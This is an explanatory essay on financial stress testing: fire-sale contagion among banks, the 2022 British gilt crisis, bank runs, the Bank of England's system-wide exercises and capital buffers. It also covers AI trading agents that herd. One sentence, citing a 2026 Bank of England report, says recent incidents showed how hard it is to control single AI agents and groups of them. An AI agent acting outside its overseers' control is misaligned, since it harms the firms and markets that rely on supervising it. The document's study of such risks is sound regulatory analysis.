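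AV = (1/*E*) × Σ<sub>*n*</sub> *γ*<sub>*n*</sub> *a*<sub>*n*</sub> *b*<sub>*n*</sub> *r*<sub>*n*</sub>

The ten banks hold 1,000 of the same asset, and each unit sold lowers its price by 0.005 percent, so *γ*<sub>*n*</sub> is 0.05. The sum is 10 × 0.05 × 19, or 9.5, which is 19 percent of their combined capital of 50. That is 0.95 per bank, higher than the 0.76 in the table because the formula applies the price fall to everything the banks held before they sold. The formula also leaves out the direct loss and stops after one round.

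Because the four terms multiply, it matters which banks hold which assets. A shock does more harm if it hits an asset that heavily indebted banks own. Splitting a large bank into smaller ones with the same mix of assets and debt may have other merits, but it leaves the total harm unchanged, since the small banks together sell exactly what the large one would have sold.

In the October 2012 version, Greenwood and colleagues applied the formula to the 90 banks in the European stress test of July 2011, whose published results listed each bank's holdings. They assumed that the debt of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain lost half its value. The direct loss was €381 billion, or 40 percent of the banks' capital. Forced sales then caused further losses equal to 245 percent of capital, about six times the direct loss. HSBC, the largest of the banks, was not among the ten that contributed most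 to these losses. Bankia, a much smaller Spanish bank, ranked sixth because it would have had to sell 92 percent of its assets and its holdings were much like those of the other banks.

The 245 percent estimate depends too heavily on one assumption to serve as a forecast. Greenwood and colleagues assumed that every €10 billion of sales lowers an asset's price by 0.1 percent, for government bonds and business loans alike. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the estimate would drop to about 25 percent. They note that loans are harder to sell than this assumption implies, which would raise the estimate, and that banks would sell the most easily sold assets first, which would lower it. Only Greece later restructured its debt, so the estimate was never tested.

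Share prices give the model's ranking of banks some support. European bank shares fell by an average of 54 percent between the end of 2009 and September 2011. They fell further at banks that the model rated as more exposed to other banks' sales, even after the researchers allowed for the banks' direct holdings of the five countries' debt. Each standard deviation of this exposure went with an extra fall of 5 percentage points. This is a modest effect in a sample of 49 banks, but a component test would have missed it, because this exposure was almost unrelated to a bank's direct exposure.

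Duarte and Eisenbach (2013), in *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk*, applied a version of the same formula to large American banks. In the 2019 revision, they gave every bank the same shock in every quarter from 1999 to 2016 and tracked how the losses from forced sales changed. They reported an index instead of dollar amounts because published estimates of the price effect differ by orders of magnitude. The index began to rise quickly in 2004, had more than doubled by the end of 2006 and peaked in 2008 at three times its starting level. By 2015 it had fallen to about 40 percent of that level.

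In an earlier version, Eisenbach and Duarte (2014) estimated that a 1 percent shock to commercial banks' assets in early 2013 would cause forced-sale losses equal to 21 percent of their capital. That is close to the 19 percent in the ten-bank example, so the example's numbers are not unrealistic. But both figures depend on how far forced sales push down prices, which nobody has measured well for bank loans.

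The rise from 2004 is the most useful finding for a supervisor, because it came while markets were calm. Duarte and Eisenbach compared their index with 35 other measures of systemic risk, many of them based on market prices, and found that only four captured the slow build-up. Banks that they rated as more vulnerable at the end of 2004 later received more public capital in the crisis. They used only data that existed at each date, but they designed the index after 2008, when they already knew that forced sales had mattered, so it may not detect the next crisis.

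They also found that, for most of the period, the real banking system was over 20 percent more vulnerable than a hypothetical one with the same total assets and debt spread evenly across identical banks, because hard-to-sell assets were concentrated in large banks with a lot of debt. The ten-bank example therefore overstates the danger by having all ten banks hold the same thing, but understates it by leaving out this concentration.

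### The British gilt crisis of 2022

British pension funds owe pensions that fall due over several decades. When long-term interest rates fall, the funds need more money today to cover those promises. Long-dated gilts (British government bonds) rise in price at the same time, so holding them offers protection. Many pension funds also put money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy more gilts. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) reports that LDI funds held about £300 billion of assets in September 2022.

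On Friday 23 September, the British government announced a budget that investors expected to require much more borrowing. Long-term gilt yields, the interest rates that gilts pay at their current price, rose by 0.3 percentage points that day, and 30-year yields rose by another 0.5 points on Monday. Prices fall when yields rise, and a 1-point rise lowers the price of a 20-year gilt by roughly 20 percent.

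In a letter to Parliament, Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described what followed. By Monday evening, LDI managers were warning that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a short time, in a market that usually traded £12 billion a day. On Tuesday, yields fell and then rose by 0.67 percentage points. That evening, several managers told the Bank that many funds would soon owe more than they owned and would probably start to wind up the next morning. The banks that had lent to them held gilts as security and would probably have sold those too. Each sale would have lowered prices, weakened the remaining funds and led to more sales.

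The Bank of England announced on Wednesday that it would buy gilts, at first up to £5 billion a day. The 30-year yield fell by more than 1 percentage point that day. By 5 October, the date of Cunliffe's letter, the Bank had bought only £3.7 billion in six auctions. Pressure continued, and Cunliffe wrote again on 18 October about an expansion of the programme the week before. Still, yields had fallen sharply before the Bank had bought much, which suggests that sellers and buyers were responding largely to the promise of a buyer.

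Pinter and colleagues estimate that LDI funds sold about £25 billion of gilts in the five weeks after the budget. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, put the sales at £23 billion in three weeks, according to Pensions Expert's *LDI funds sold 23bn of gilts during market turmoil*, while an earlier study by Pinter put them at £36 billion, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores ‘anatomy’ of gilts crisis*. To separate the effect of these sales from that of the budget, Pinter and colleagues compared gilts that would mature at about the same time but that LDI funds held in different amounts. The budget should have affected such gilts equally. At the worst point, the gilts that LDI funds held heavily were about 7 percent cheaper than the others. The researchers conclude from this that forced sales caused about half of the total fall in prices. That figure could be too low, because the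 comparison can't detect any effect that the sales had on all gilts at once.

This estimate may also help explain why earlier tests gave no warning. In 2018, the Bank examined whether the pension schemes that used derivatives most heavily could meet demands for cash if interest rates suddenly rose by 1 percentage point. Cunliffe writes that other tests assumed a rise of 1 point at most. That seemed severe, since the largest daily rise in long yields since 2000 had been 0.29 points. In September 2022, the 30-year yield rose by 1.6 points within days. If about half of that rise came from forced sales, the outside shock was around 0.8 points, within the range the tests covered. The calculation is rough, because the two figures don't cover exactly the same bonds and days. But it suggests that the testers may have chosen a reasonable shock and still badly underestimated how far yields would move.

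The pension schemes that owned the LDI funds were not short of money. Pinter and colleagues imagine a scheme with £100 that wants to hold £150 of gilts. If it could borrow the extra £50 itself, a 20 percent fall in gilt prices would leave it with £120 of gilts against £50 of debt, so it could still repay the loan. If it instead puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 to buy the gilts, and keeps its other £70 elsewhere, the same fall wipes out the fund's capital. The scheme can refill the fund from its £70, but the trustees may have to approve the transfer and the lenders want their money immediately, so the fund sells gilts.

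Funds that pooled the money of many small schemes had the most trouble, because so many trustees had to act at once. They sold about 11 percentage points more of their gilts than funds with a single owner. Debt in LDI funds was at most 20 percent of the combined assets of the funds and the schemes behind them. Pinter and colleagues therefore blame the separation between the funds and the schemes more than the borrowing.

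Supporters of component tests can also cite this case. Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* reports that Cunliffe confirmed to members of Parliament that the Bank had not run stress tests on LDI funds. A test of a single pooled fund, with a large enough rise in yields and a realistic delay before new money arrived, would have shown how quickly the fund could lose its capital. The tester could have run it without a model of the gilt market, but would have needed one to know how large a rise to test.

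### When full data leave the outcome open

The ten banks have only one possible outcome, so anyone who knows their balance sheets and the price effect can work out the table. In other cases, supervisors may need more than data about every bank and every link between them. *Interconnectedness as a Source of Uncertainty in Systemic Risk* (Roukny, Battiston and Stiglitz, 2018) shows that, in a model of banks that lend to one another, a regulator with complete knowledge of the network can still find more than one outcome that fits the facts.

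In a small example, three banks form a ring in which each has lent 10 to the next. Each also has ordinary loans of 90, so its assets are 100. It owes 85 to depositors and 10 to the bank that lent to it, which leaves capital of 5. Each bank then loses 1 on its ordinary loans. If a bank fails, legal costs and hurried sales use up another 5 of its assets, and its depositors have first claim on what remains.

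Suppose every bank expects the next one to repay it. Each then has 89 in loans and a claim worth its full 10, against debts of 95. That leaves capital of 4, so each bank can pay and the expectation is correct.

Now suppose every bank expects the next to repay nothing. Each then has assets of 89 and debts of 95, so it fails. The costs of failure reduce its assets to 84, which is less than it owes its depositors. It repays nothing to the bank that lent to it, so this expectation was also correct.

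The balance sheets and the loss are the same in both cases, so a supervisor who knows every number still can't tell which outcome will follow. Each bank's ability to pay depends on being paid by another bank, and because the lending forms a ring, that payment depends in turn on its own. If one bank had no claim on any other, the supervisor could work out whether it can pay and then move along the chain to a single answer, but a closed chain of lending has no such bank.

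Full data would still help. The supervisor could see that the three banks are in a ring and ask them to cancel their debts to one another. Each would then have 89 in loans against 85 in deposits, and the bad outcome would no longer be possible. Cancelling debts is harder in real networks, which contain thousands of contracts with different amounts and due dates. But the supervisor could still use the data to find where the outcome is uncertain, even when the data aren't enough to determine it.

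### Why a sound bank can suffer a run

A bank run has the same structure, with depositors in place of the other banks. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out the standard model in 1983. A bank promises depositors they can withdraw their money at any time, but it has lent most of it to borrowers who repay over years. If it has to sell the loans in a hurry, it gets less than they are worth.

Suppose the bank with assets of 100 and deposits of 95 holds 10 in cash and 90 in loans, and that a quick sale brings in only 80 percent of a loan's value. If depositors withdraw 30, the bank pays out its cash and sells loans worth 25 to raise the other 20. It now has loans of 65 and deposits of 65, so its capital is gone. If depositors withdraw any more, the bank can no longer repay everyone, and those who wait will lose money.

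A depositor who expects few withdrawals can safely leave her money in the bank. If she expects withdrawals of more than 30, she should take her money out at once, even if she is sure that every borrower will repay. When enough depositors expect the bank to fail, their withdrawals make it fail. Depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank in this way in March 2023, though the bank had also made real losses.

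Losses and depositors' beliefs interact. If the bank has already lost 1 on its loans, it can survive withdrawals of only 26 instead of 30. In this example, each extra 1 of capital lets it survive another 4 of withdrawals. Capital therefore makes a run less likely to succeed and gives depositors less reason to start one. This supports the argument that capital protects a bank against losses whatever their cause, but only up to a point. To survive the withdrawal of all 95 of its current deposits, the bank would need capital of more than 20, and no stress test requires anything like that.

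A credible promise can stop a run at little cost. If the government insures deposits, a depositor has no reason to care what the others do, and the insurer may never have to pay. The Treasury's fund in 2009 and the Bank of England's offer to buy gilts probably both helped in this way. A bank's risk is therefore hard to judge without knowing what the authorities will do. Two banks with identical balance sheets can face quite different risks if depositors expect a rescue for only one of them.

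### Do these models treat bankers as machines?

The ten banks sell by a fixed rule at any price, even when selling is unwise. Real bankers look ahead, and one who sees that others will soon have to sell might raise capital early, start with the assets that are easiest to sell, or persuade her lenders to wait. Investors with cash might also buy when prices are low and so stop the fall. Greenwood and colleagues openly leave these responses out. They assume that all banks are at their debt limits, respond at once and sell part of every asset they own.

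Duarte and Eisenbach replace the fixed rule with an estimate of how banks have actually behaved. In their data, the average bank closed about a quarter of the gap between its actual and desired debt every three months. The ten banks, which close the whole gap immediately, are an extreme case. But slower adjustment didn't remove the danger, and their index still rises before 2008 with this more realistic behaviour included.

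In some markets, firms really do follow rules that make them sell as prices fall. LDI funds sold gilts because their loan contracts required them to provide more security as prices fell, and even a manager who thought gilts were far too cheap had to meet the demand or default. The portfolio insurers of 1987 had chosen a formula in advance so that nobody would have to use judgement in a falling market. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily, faced similar pressure in 1998. Many other traders had copied its positions, and as some of them sold, prices moved against the rest, whose lenders then demanded more cash, forcing them to sell as well.

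Foresight can also make matters worse. Depositors in a run withdraw because they have thought about what others will do. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) models traders who adjust their positions to the risk they perceive, and those adjustments create the actual risk. In the model's solution, perceived and actual risk are equal. When traders expect trouble, they act in ways that make prices swing, so their expectation comes true. A buyer's foresight may not help either, because if she expects more forced sales tomorrow, she has good reason to wait. Before the Bank of England stepped in, some LDI funds tried to sell gilts and couldn't find buyers.

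The objection casts more doubt on the estimated size of losses from forced sales than on the mechanism that produces them. To calculate those losses in advance, a tester has to know how banks will behave at the time, and past behaviour is an unreliable guide. Duarte and Eisenbach found that the speed at which banks cut their debt was roughly constant until 2006 and then rose by more than half by 2008. A tester who had measured it carefully in 2005 would have expected much slower sales than those that followed.

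## The case for testing the whole system

Past behaviour is a poor guide to how firms will act in a crisis, so in an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 financial firms what each would do in the same hypothetical crisis. It then worked out the combined effect of their answers and asked them again.

Supporters of such system-wide tests want to include the missing interaction. In *The SWES*, a speech about the Bank's exercise, Foulger (2024) argued that this can reveal risks that a test of one sector may miss.

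### How the Bank of England ran its exercise

The Bank of England (2024) calls its "system-wide exploratory scenario" the first exercise of its kind in the world. The participants were banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. Together they accounted for over 60 percent of gilt trading in 2023 and covered more than 90 percent of the liability-driven investment (LDI) funds that use borrowed money, the kind at the centre of the 2022 gilt crisis.

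In the scenario, which lasted ten business days, geopolitical tensions suddenly worsened, gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, and the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rose by 1.3 points. A mid-sized hedge fund defaulted. The Bank supplied a day-by-day story and daily values for about 40 market prices and rates.

In the first round, each fund, insurer and pension scheme calculated its losses day by day, listed what it would sell, buy or borrow, and explained why. Banks stated how much they would lend to these clients and how many bonds they would buy from them. Every participant also estimated its margin payments, the cash or securities that one side of a trade must hand over when its position loses value or becomes riskier. Bank of England staff queried unclear answers, then added up all the responses and scaled the totals to include firms that had not taken part. They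 also compared what each firm expected from others with what those others planned to do.

Staff then met the participants and told them where their expectations clashed. Staff used the first-round answers to make the second-round scenario more severe. In it, corporate bonds lost more value, and firms found it harder to borrow against gilts and to hedge their positions. The participants then revised their plans.

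### What the firms had not expected

More than half of the fund managers counted on extra repo, in effect a short-term loan secured on bonds, to meet at least some urgent cash needs. When staff checked this against the banks' answers, they found that over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. The banks had enough money to lend but worried that clients might default.

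In a test of one fund manager alone, extra repo would probably have counted as a source of cash, because the manager expected to get it and could not see the banks' plans. The mistake did little damage in this scenario, since most funds needed only small amounts and had other cash. It would have mattered more if they had started with smaller reserves.

The sterling corporate bond market had a more serious problem, which began with cautious LDI funds. Since the 2022 crisis, regulators had expected these funds to hold enough spare assets to survive a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points, so the funds could meet their margin payments in the exercise, mostly by handing over gilts. But they wanted to refill their reserves within days, and asked their pension schemes for about £16.5 billion. Many schemes had agreed in advance which assets to sell if this happened, and large schemes often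 raised the money by selling corporate bonds.

Insurers, investment funds and banks were selling the same bonds. Banks usually buy bonds from hurried sellers and hold them until other buyers arrive, but they were willing to take only about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85 percent of that. Sell orders worth about £3 billion went unfilled. In the second round, at lower prices, orders worth about £2 billion still went unfilled. Other investors said they would buy eventually, but many needed weeks or months to study the bonds, raise money or get permission.

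The gilt market held up much better. Sales were about £4.7 billion, whereas the Bank says LDI and pension funds sold roughly £38 billion in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis. The larger reserves protected gilts, but refilling them moved some of the selling into a smaller market. Smaller reserves would probably have caused more selling overall.

The exercise did not find a self-feeding collapse in corporate bonds like the one in gilts in 2022. Most sellers in the exercise needed to raise a sum that did not grow much as prices fell, so lower prices forced them to sell only somewhat more bonds. This result is evidence against the suspicion that system-wide tests will show a spiral in every market they cover.

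### Would firms do what they said?

Firms had months to answer the Bank of England's questions and no money at stake, and the Bank accepts that decision makers in a real crisis may be more cautious about buying bonds. This matters most for the reassuring finding on gilts. Gilt sales used up 70 percent of what banks were willing to hold at the scenario's prices, and another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest. If banks had found it much harder to hedge, the same sales would have come to 130 percent of what they were willing to hold. The finding on corporate bonds is more reliable, because more cautious banks would have left even more of them unsold.

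Some answers are also more reliable than others. A pension scheme that has already signed instructions to sell certain bonds will probably sell them, and the LDI managers who carry out such instructions said they had very little discretion. A bank that says it would buy £500 million of gilts in a falling market is guessing whether it would be willing to take that risk.

Firms' answers in a system-wide exercise can go out of date even if they were accurate when given. The firms started from their positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. By November 2024, when the Bank of England published its report, the funds had become net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if the shock hit at that point and banks cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10 percent, the funds might sell up to £5 billion of additional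 gilts. That would more than double the sales in the exercise and exhaust the amount the banks were willing to hold.

The Bank of England's exercise also had only two rounds, whereas the ten banks in the earlier example went on losing capital well after their second round of sales. The exercise stopped with £2 billion of bonds unsold, so it didn't establish the price at which buyers would have taken them. Bank of England staff also decided how far prices should fall between the rounds, so the feedback partly reflects their judgement. More rounds would have been slow, since the first began in November 2023 and the second came only after June 2024, according to the Bank's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page.

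The Bank also had to decide what the test would cover. It concentrated on sterling markets, but the hedge funds told it that losing access to repo on US government bonds would hurt them far more than losing it on gilts, which made up only about 6 percent of their repo business. The two-week scenario also excluded large losses on bank loans, because a recession takes longer than that to lead to unpaid debts.

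### A second exercise, on private markets

A second exercise covers some of what the first left out: private equity funds, which buy companies, and private credit funds, which lend to companies without going through a bank or the bond market. The Bank of England reports that companies backed by private equity owe up to 15 percent of British corporate debt and employ more than two million people. In the Bank's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes*, the governor wrote that one reason for the exercise is that these markets have grown a great deal and have not been through a severe downturn at their current size.

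The Bank of England launched its private markets exercise in December 2025 and sent out the scenario the following June. Its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a global recession lasting five years, long enough for companies to default and loans to fall due. In the scenario, share prices drop by 35 percent, inflation reaches 7 percent and the British economy shrinks by 4 percent, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the exercise again has two rounds.

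The Bank of England wants to know whether lenders could together leave sound companies unable to renew their loans if each lender became more careful. On 18 November 2026, one of its senior officials said interim results would come soon, according to Trading Center's *Bank of England studia il contagio del credito privato* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report. The final report is due in early 2027.

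### Simulated institutions and tests that start from failure

A computer simulation can run thousands of rounds in the time it takes to hold one meeting with a pension scheme. The modeller gives each simulated institution a balance sheet and a rule for reacting to losses, then applies a shock. Each institution places its orders, the program calculates a new price from the total, and the institutions react to that price. The ten-bank example was a very small simulation of this kind, with identical banks and one asset. A realistic one might have hundreds of institutions with different holdings, rules and lenders.

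The modeller has to supply the rules, and the results can depend heavily on them, as in the ten-bank example. Modellers can at least run the simulation under many different rules and report which results hold across them. The Bank of England says that central banks' earlier system-wide exercises mostly relied on models, and that the difficulty of capturing complex behaviour limited the exercises' influence on policy. The Bank used its own model to check the firms' answers, and now plans to develop its modelling while continuing to talk to firms about how they would act.

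Simulations also make it easier to run a reverse stress test, which starts from a failure and searches for events that would cause it. Suppose a supervisor defines failure for the ten banks as capital below 3. A bank tested alone, starting with capital of 5, fails if it loses more than 2. If all ten banks sell as they did before, an initial loss of about 0.55 each is enough, because the forced sales eventually cost each bank another 1.45. The supervisor can also keep the initial loss at 1 and vary how much sales lower prices. The banks then fail if every 100 of sales lowers the price by more than about 0.36 percent.

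This way, she doesn't have to guess which crisis will come, but she still has to assume how banks behave. The search may also turn up dozens of ways to fail, without showing which are likely. She needs other evidence to decide whether a price effect of 0.36 percent is realistic.

The Bank of England used similar reasoning on a small scale when it told banks to assume they had already decided to cut their gilt repo lending by 15 percent. It asked them which clients would lose out and what might have led to the decision. Hedge funds would have faced the largest cuts, equal to about 30 percent of their gilt repo borrowing. The banks said the most likely causes were trouble with their own funding, cash or debt limits, or serious fears that clients would default. Several LDI managers said they would have to sell gilts if banks refused to renew their loans.

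### AI agents that trade alike

Testers can put a copy of an AI agent into a simulation, which they can't do with a pension trustee, so they can observe some of the behaviour they would otherwise have to assume. A shop could test its pricing agent against other agents that respond to its prices, instead of against last year's prices. A financial regulator could put hundreds of trading agents into a simulated market, lower the price of an asset and see how many sell at once. The regulator could also vary how many agents use the same underlying model, to learn whether similarity makes the selling worse.

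She would still need a realistic market, and she would have to persuade competing firms to lend her their agents. She would also have to model the people who supervise the agents, withdraw money from them or switch them off.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee has recommended that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks set off by AI. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, agreed in her letter *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that stress testing is valuable here, but did not announce a separate AI test. The Bank is instead developing scenarios of how AI might affect the economy and markets, which will feed into its existing stress tests.

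Breeden also confirmed that the Bank is working with other countries' authorities on simulations of AI trading agents, to find out when such agents would trade alike and so deepen a crisis. The work could also explore whether developers should build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. Her letter of April 2026 gave no results. At that point, the Bank saw no evidence that financial firms were using generative AI or AI agents in a way that threatened the whole system, though it expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of agents.

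Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, have tried to estimate how much AI traders might add to market losses. In their model, these traders rely on partly the same signal, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Their predictions also influence the values they are trying to predict, and developers retrain the systems on the resulting prices. The strength of the feedback is

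*r* = *φρβ*/*λ*′

where *φ* is the share of institutions that use AI, *ρ* is how alike their signals are, *β* is how strongly predictions affect what they predict, and *λ*′ is how far trades move the price. The model multiplies severe losses by 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.35, a first loss of 10 leads to another 3.5, then about 1.2, and so on, for a total of about 15.4. If either *ρ* or *β* is zero, the multiplier is 1, so similar signals alone don't amplify losses in this model.

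Meng and Chen use price data and American investment managers' quarterly reports of their holdings to estimate *φ* at 0.70, *ρ* at 0.60 and *β* at 0.28. They conclude that *r* lies between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make severe losses 18 to 54 percent larger. They also found that the returns of managers they classed as AI users varied 1.08 times as much in stressed periods as in calm ones, an increase that could be due to chance, compared with 1.41 times as much for other managers. This is consistent with AI users making the same errors in calm and stressed periods.

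The 18 to 54 percent range is best read as an illustration. Meng and Chen infer the 70 percent adoption rate from the growing similarity of managers' holdings, which could also have other causes. They acknowledge that their estimate of *β* doesn't establish cause and effect, and that quarterly data contain few crises. Oddly, their formula also makes losses grow more in a market where trades move prices less, because *λ*′ is in the denominator. Meng and Chen describe a falling price effect as a loss of market depth, but economists normally take it to mean that depth has increased.

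### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Firms usually choose a forecasting model by testing several on past data and taking the most accurate. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, asks whether that ranking still holds once people act on the forecasts. His argument is mathematical and uses no market data.

In his example, a signal indicates how much a price will rise. A bold model forecasts the full amount, and a cautious one forecasts a quarter of it. When nobody trades on either forecast, the price rises on average by the amount the signal indicates, so the bold model is more accurate. When funds trade on a forecast, their trades use up part of the expected gain, and the later price rise shrinks by 1.35 × *α* × the forecast, where *α* measures how widely funds have adopted the model. The table shows what happens when the signal indicates a rise of 1, leaving out random noise.

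| Adoption (*α*) | Price rise if funds follow the bold model | Bold model's error | Price rise if funds follow the cautious model | Cautious model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.444 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.35 | 1.35 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The bold model's forecasts are perfect when no fund uses it, but they become badly wrong if every fund does. The cautious model becomes more accurate as more funds adopt it, because the price moves closer to its low forecast. A ranking based on past data would pick the bold model in every case.

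Schmitt also proves that testers can't learn from past data how large this effect will be. Suppose the outcome is *μ*(*H*) + *βA* plus noise, where *H* is the history that the model sees, *μ*(*H*) is what would happen without the model, and *A* is the action that people take because of its forecast. This *β* plays a similar role to the one in Meng and Chen's model, but here it measures the effect of actions on the outcome. Before release, *A* is always zero, so *βA* is zero whatever *β* is. A tester with a century of data would know *μ* very well but nothing about *β*. This formalizes what went wrong with portfolio insurance in 1987.

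Testers can estimate *β* by varying the action. A fund could randomly make some orders larger than others and compare how the price moves afterwards. In Schmitt's simple linear model, this turns the problem into an ordinary statistical one, and the limit he proves on the error halves each time the number of trades quadruples. Past data may also be good enough if the model will have little influence on its surroundings. Relying on past data may be safe for a very complex model that controls little money but not for a simple one that controls a lot.

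The random trial works best for small extensions of current use. One fund that varies its own orders learns how the market responds to one fund. To predict what happens when every fund adopts the same model, it has to assume that the effect keeps growing in the same way. Schmitt notes that in real markets the effect of an order grows more slowly than its size, so fitting a straight line would bias the estimate. Extrapolating can also underestimate the effect, as the Millennium Bridge showed.

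### Finding how losses spread without predicting crises

Nobody can properly backtest the Bank of England's exercise, because the scenario it describes has never happened to firms with those positions. The Bank reported in November 2026 that the markets for gilts and gilt repo had worked well while yields rose. This doesn't confirm the exercise's favourable finding about gilts, because the test scenario was a sudden shock that included a hedge fund's default. If the gilt market had stopped working, the Bank could have said that hedge funds' positions had changed since 2023.

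Supporters reply that such a test should reveal the channels through which losses spread, and needn't estimate how likely a crisis is. The Bank of England says its results are more useful for understanding how firms behave and interact than for predicting the precise effects of a real shock. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar view among members of a panel that advises it on AI, who warned against trying to forecast specific outcomes and preferred war games that explore how things could fail.

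This is a fair defence, because people can act on a channel without knowing how likely it is. Fund managers who learn that banks may refuse them extra repo can arrange other sources of cash. When the Bank published its results in 2024, it was adding a facility to lend directly to some non-bank firms if the gilt market broke down. The pensions regulator planned to explore with the industry how to improve its data on pension schemes. Claims about single channels are also easier to check than a whole scenario. The next time markets come under strain, the Bank can see whether banks refuse to lend more against gilts.

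But a supervisor who has to set a capital requirement needs a number, and a list of channels doesn't give her one. The list also contains only channels that run through the firms and markets she chose to include. The Bank had not planned to study the market for bonds backed by mortgages and car loans, but found that this market might come under pressure similar to that on corporate bonds. It discovered this when it worked out where pension schemes would find the money for their LDI funds, and estimated that they would withdraw about £5 billion from funds that invest in these asset-backed bonds.

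## The case for preparing for what tests miss

People who favour preparation expect every test to miss some channel, as the Bank of England's exercise nearly missed the pressure on asset-backed bonds. They want to keep the harm small when that happens, and preparing for that doesn't require knowing which channel it will be.

Banks prepare mainly by holding buffers, which are capital above what they need in normal times. A supervisor can require these buffers without knowing which crisis will come. Some central bankers also argue that a crude rule can set the buffer better than a detailed estimate of each bank's risks.

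### The dog and the frisbee

The best-known version of this argument is *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials (Haldane and Madouros, 2012). The physics of a frisbee in flight is complicated, but a dog can catch one by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros think bank supervisors should likewise rely more on simple rules.

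Haldane and Madouros distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where nobody does. Under risk, a detailed rule that responds to every circumstance works best. Under uncertainty, the rule's author has to estimate the details from past data, and if the rule is complex, will mistake accidents in those data for lasting patterns. For example, an investor can divide her money equally among her investments, or divide it using a formula that estimates how each one moves with the others. They cite a study in which the formula needed more than 3,000 months of data, about 250 years, to beat the equal split.

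They also generated artificial share prices from a process they chose, then tested how well different models predicted the size of the price swings. With less than about two years of daily prices, a simple model did better than one with the same form as the process, because the correct model had more parameters to estimate. The correct model needed over 400 years of data to overtake a much simpler one. These figures depend on the process they chose, and they call the experiment illustrative.

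Bank regulators had meanwhile made their rules more detailed. The first Basel Accord, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital, was 30 pages long and sorted assets into five classes of risk. The third, agreed in 2010, brought the total to 616 pages, and by then a large bank might have to estimate several million numbers to calculate its capital requirement.

Haldane and Madouros tested whether the detail helped by looking at about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed government help. The risk-weighted capital ratios of these 37 had not differed significantly from those of the survivors. Their leverage ratios, which divide capital by total assets without risk weights, had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

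Other researchers have found much the same for large banks. A later Bank of England study, *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), reports that simple indicators often predicted failure better than complex ones. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang analysed 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio did better for large banks, but both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

The argument fits small banks less well. Haldane and Madouros found that among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the risk-weighted ratio helped predict which would fail and the leverage ratio did not. They suggest that small banks may have simpler risks, which a detailed rule can capture. They also suggest that the leverage limit American banks already faced may have pushed them into riskier assets, which would make the leverage ratio a worse predictor of failure.

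To choose between these explanations, they tested whether a model with five indicators predicted small banks' failures better than a single indicator. When they fitted the models to only 100 banks, each indicator alone beat the five combined. With 1,000 banks, a measure of cash and other safe assets still beat the five. This supports their general point about complexity, but it can't show whether the leverage limit had changed banks' behaviour, which matters more to a supervisor who wants to rely on such a limit.

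### What a buffer costs and how banks get round it

Even with a simple rule, someone has to choose a number. The third Basel Accord set the minimum leverage ratio at 3 percent, which lets a bank hold assets of 33 times its capital. Haldane and Madouros calculate that the largest banks would have needed a ratio above 7 percent to be safe from failure in the crisis, and that a threshold of about 4 percent would have best separated the banks that failed from those that survived. Both figures come from a single crisis, so a supervisor who uses them is still forecasting, though she has far fewer things to get right.

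A bigger buffer also costs something every year, whether or not a crisis comes. If a supervisor raised the required ratio to 7 percent, the example bank with capital of 5 and assets of 100 would have to find another 2 of capital or shrink its assets to about 71, which could cut loans to its customers by up to 29. Whether the bigger buffer is worth this cost depends on how often crises come and how bad they are, and people who favour buffers themselves say that nobody can estimate this well. They can reply that setting the buffer too low is a more costly mistake than setting it too high. Haldane and Madouros note that a financial crisis can cost as much in lost output as a war.

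The bank must also be free to use its buffer, because a buffer it can never use is just a higher minimum requirement. Each of the ten banks that sold together lost 1, and the forced sales did further damage because each bank tried to return to its old ratio. If the supervisor requires capital of only 3 and lets a bank use the other 2 in bad times, the bank can absorb the loss without selling anything. The third Basel Accord partly addresses this with a "counter-cyclical" buffer, which supervisors raise when lending grows unusually fast and can release in a downturn.

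Banks also exploit crude rules. A leverage ratio requires as much capital against a government bond as against a loan to a struggling property developer. The loan pays more interest, so a bank at its limit has good reason to sell the bond and make the loan. Haldane and Madouros raise this objection themselves, and note that regulators introduced finer risk weights because banks had evaded the five risk classes of the first Basel accord.

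But banks can exploit detailed rules too. An analysis published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) shows that banks' average risk weight fell from over 70 percent in 1993 to below 40 percent at the end of 2011. For a bank with assets of 100, this would have cut the capital needed to meet an 8 percent requirement from over 5.6 to below 3.2. Taken at face value, the drop would mean that banks' assets had become about half as risky or that banks had become twice as good at managing the risks, and both are hard to believe after 2008.

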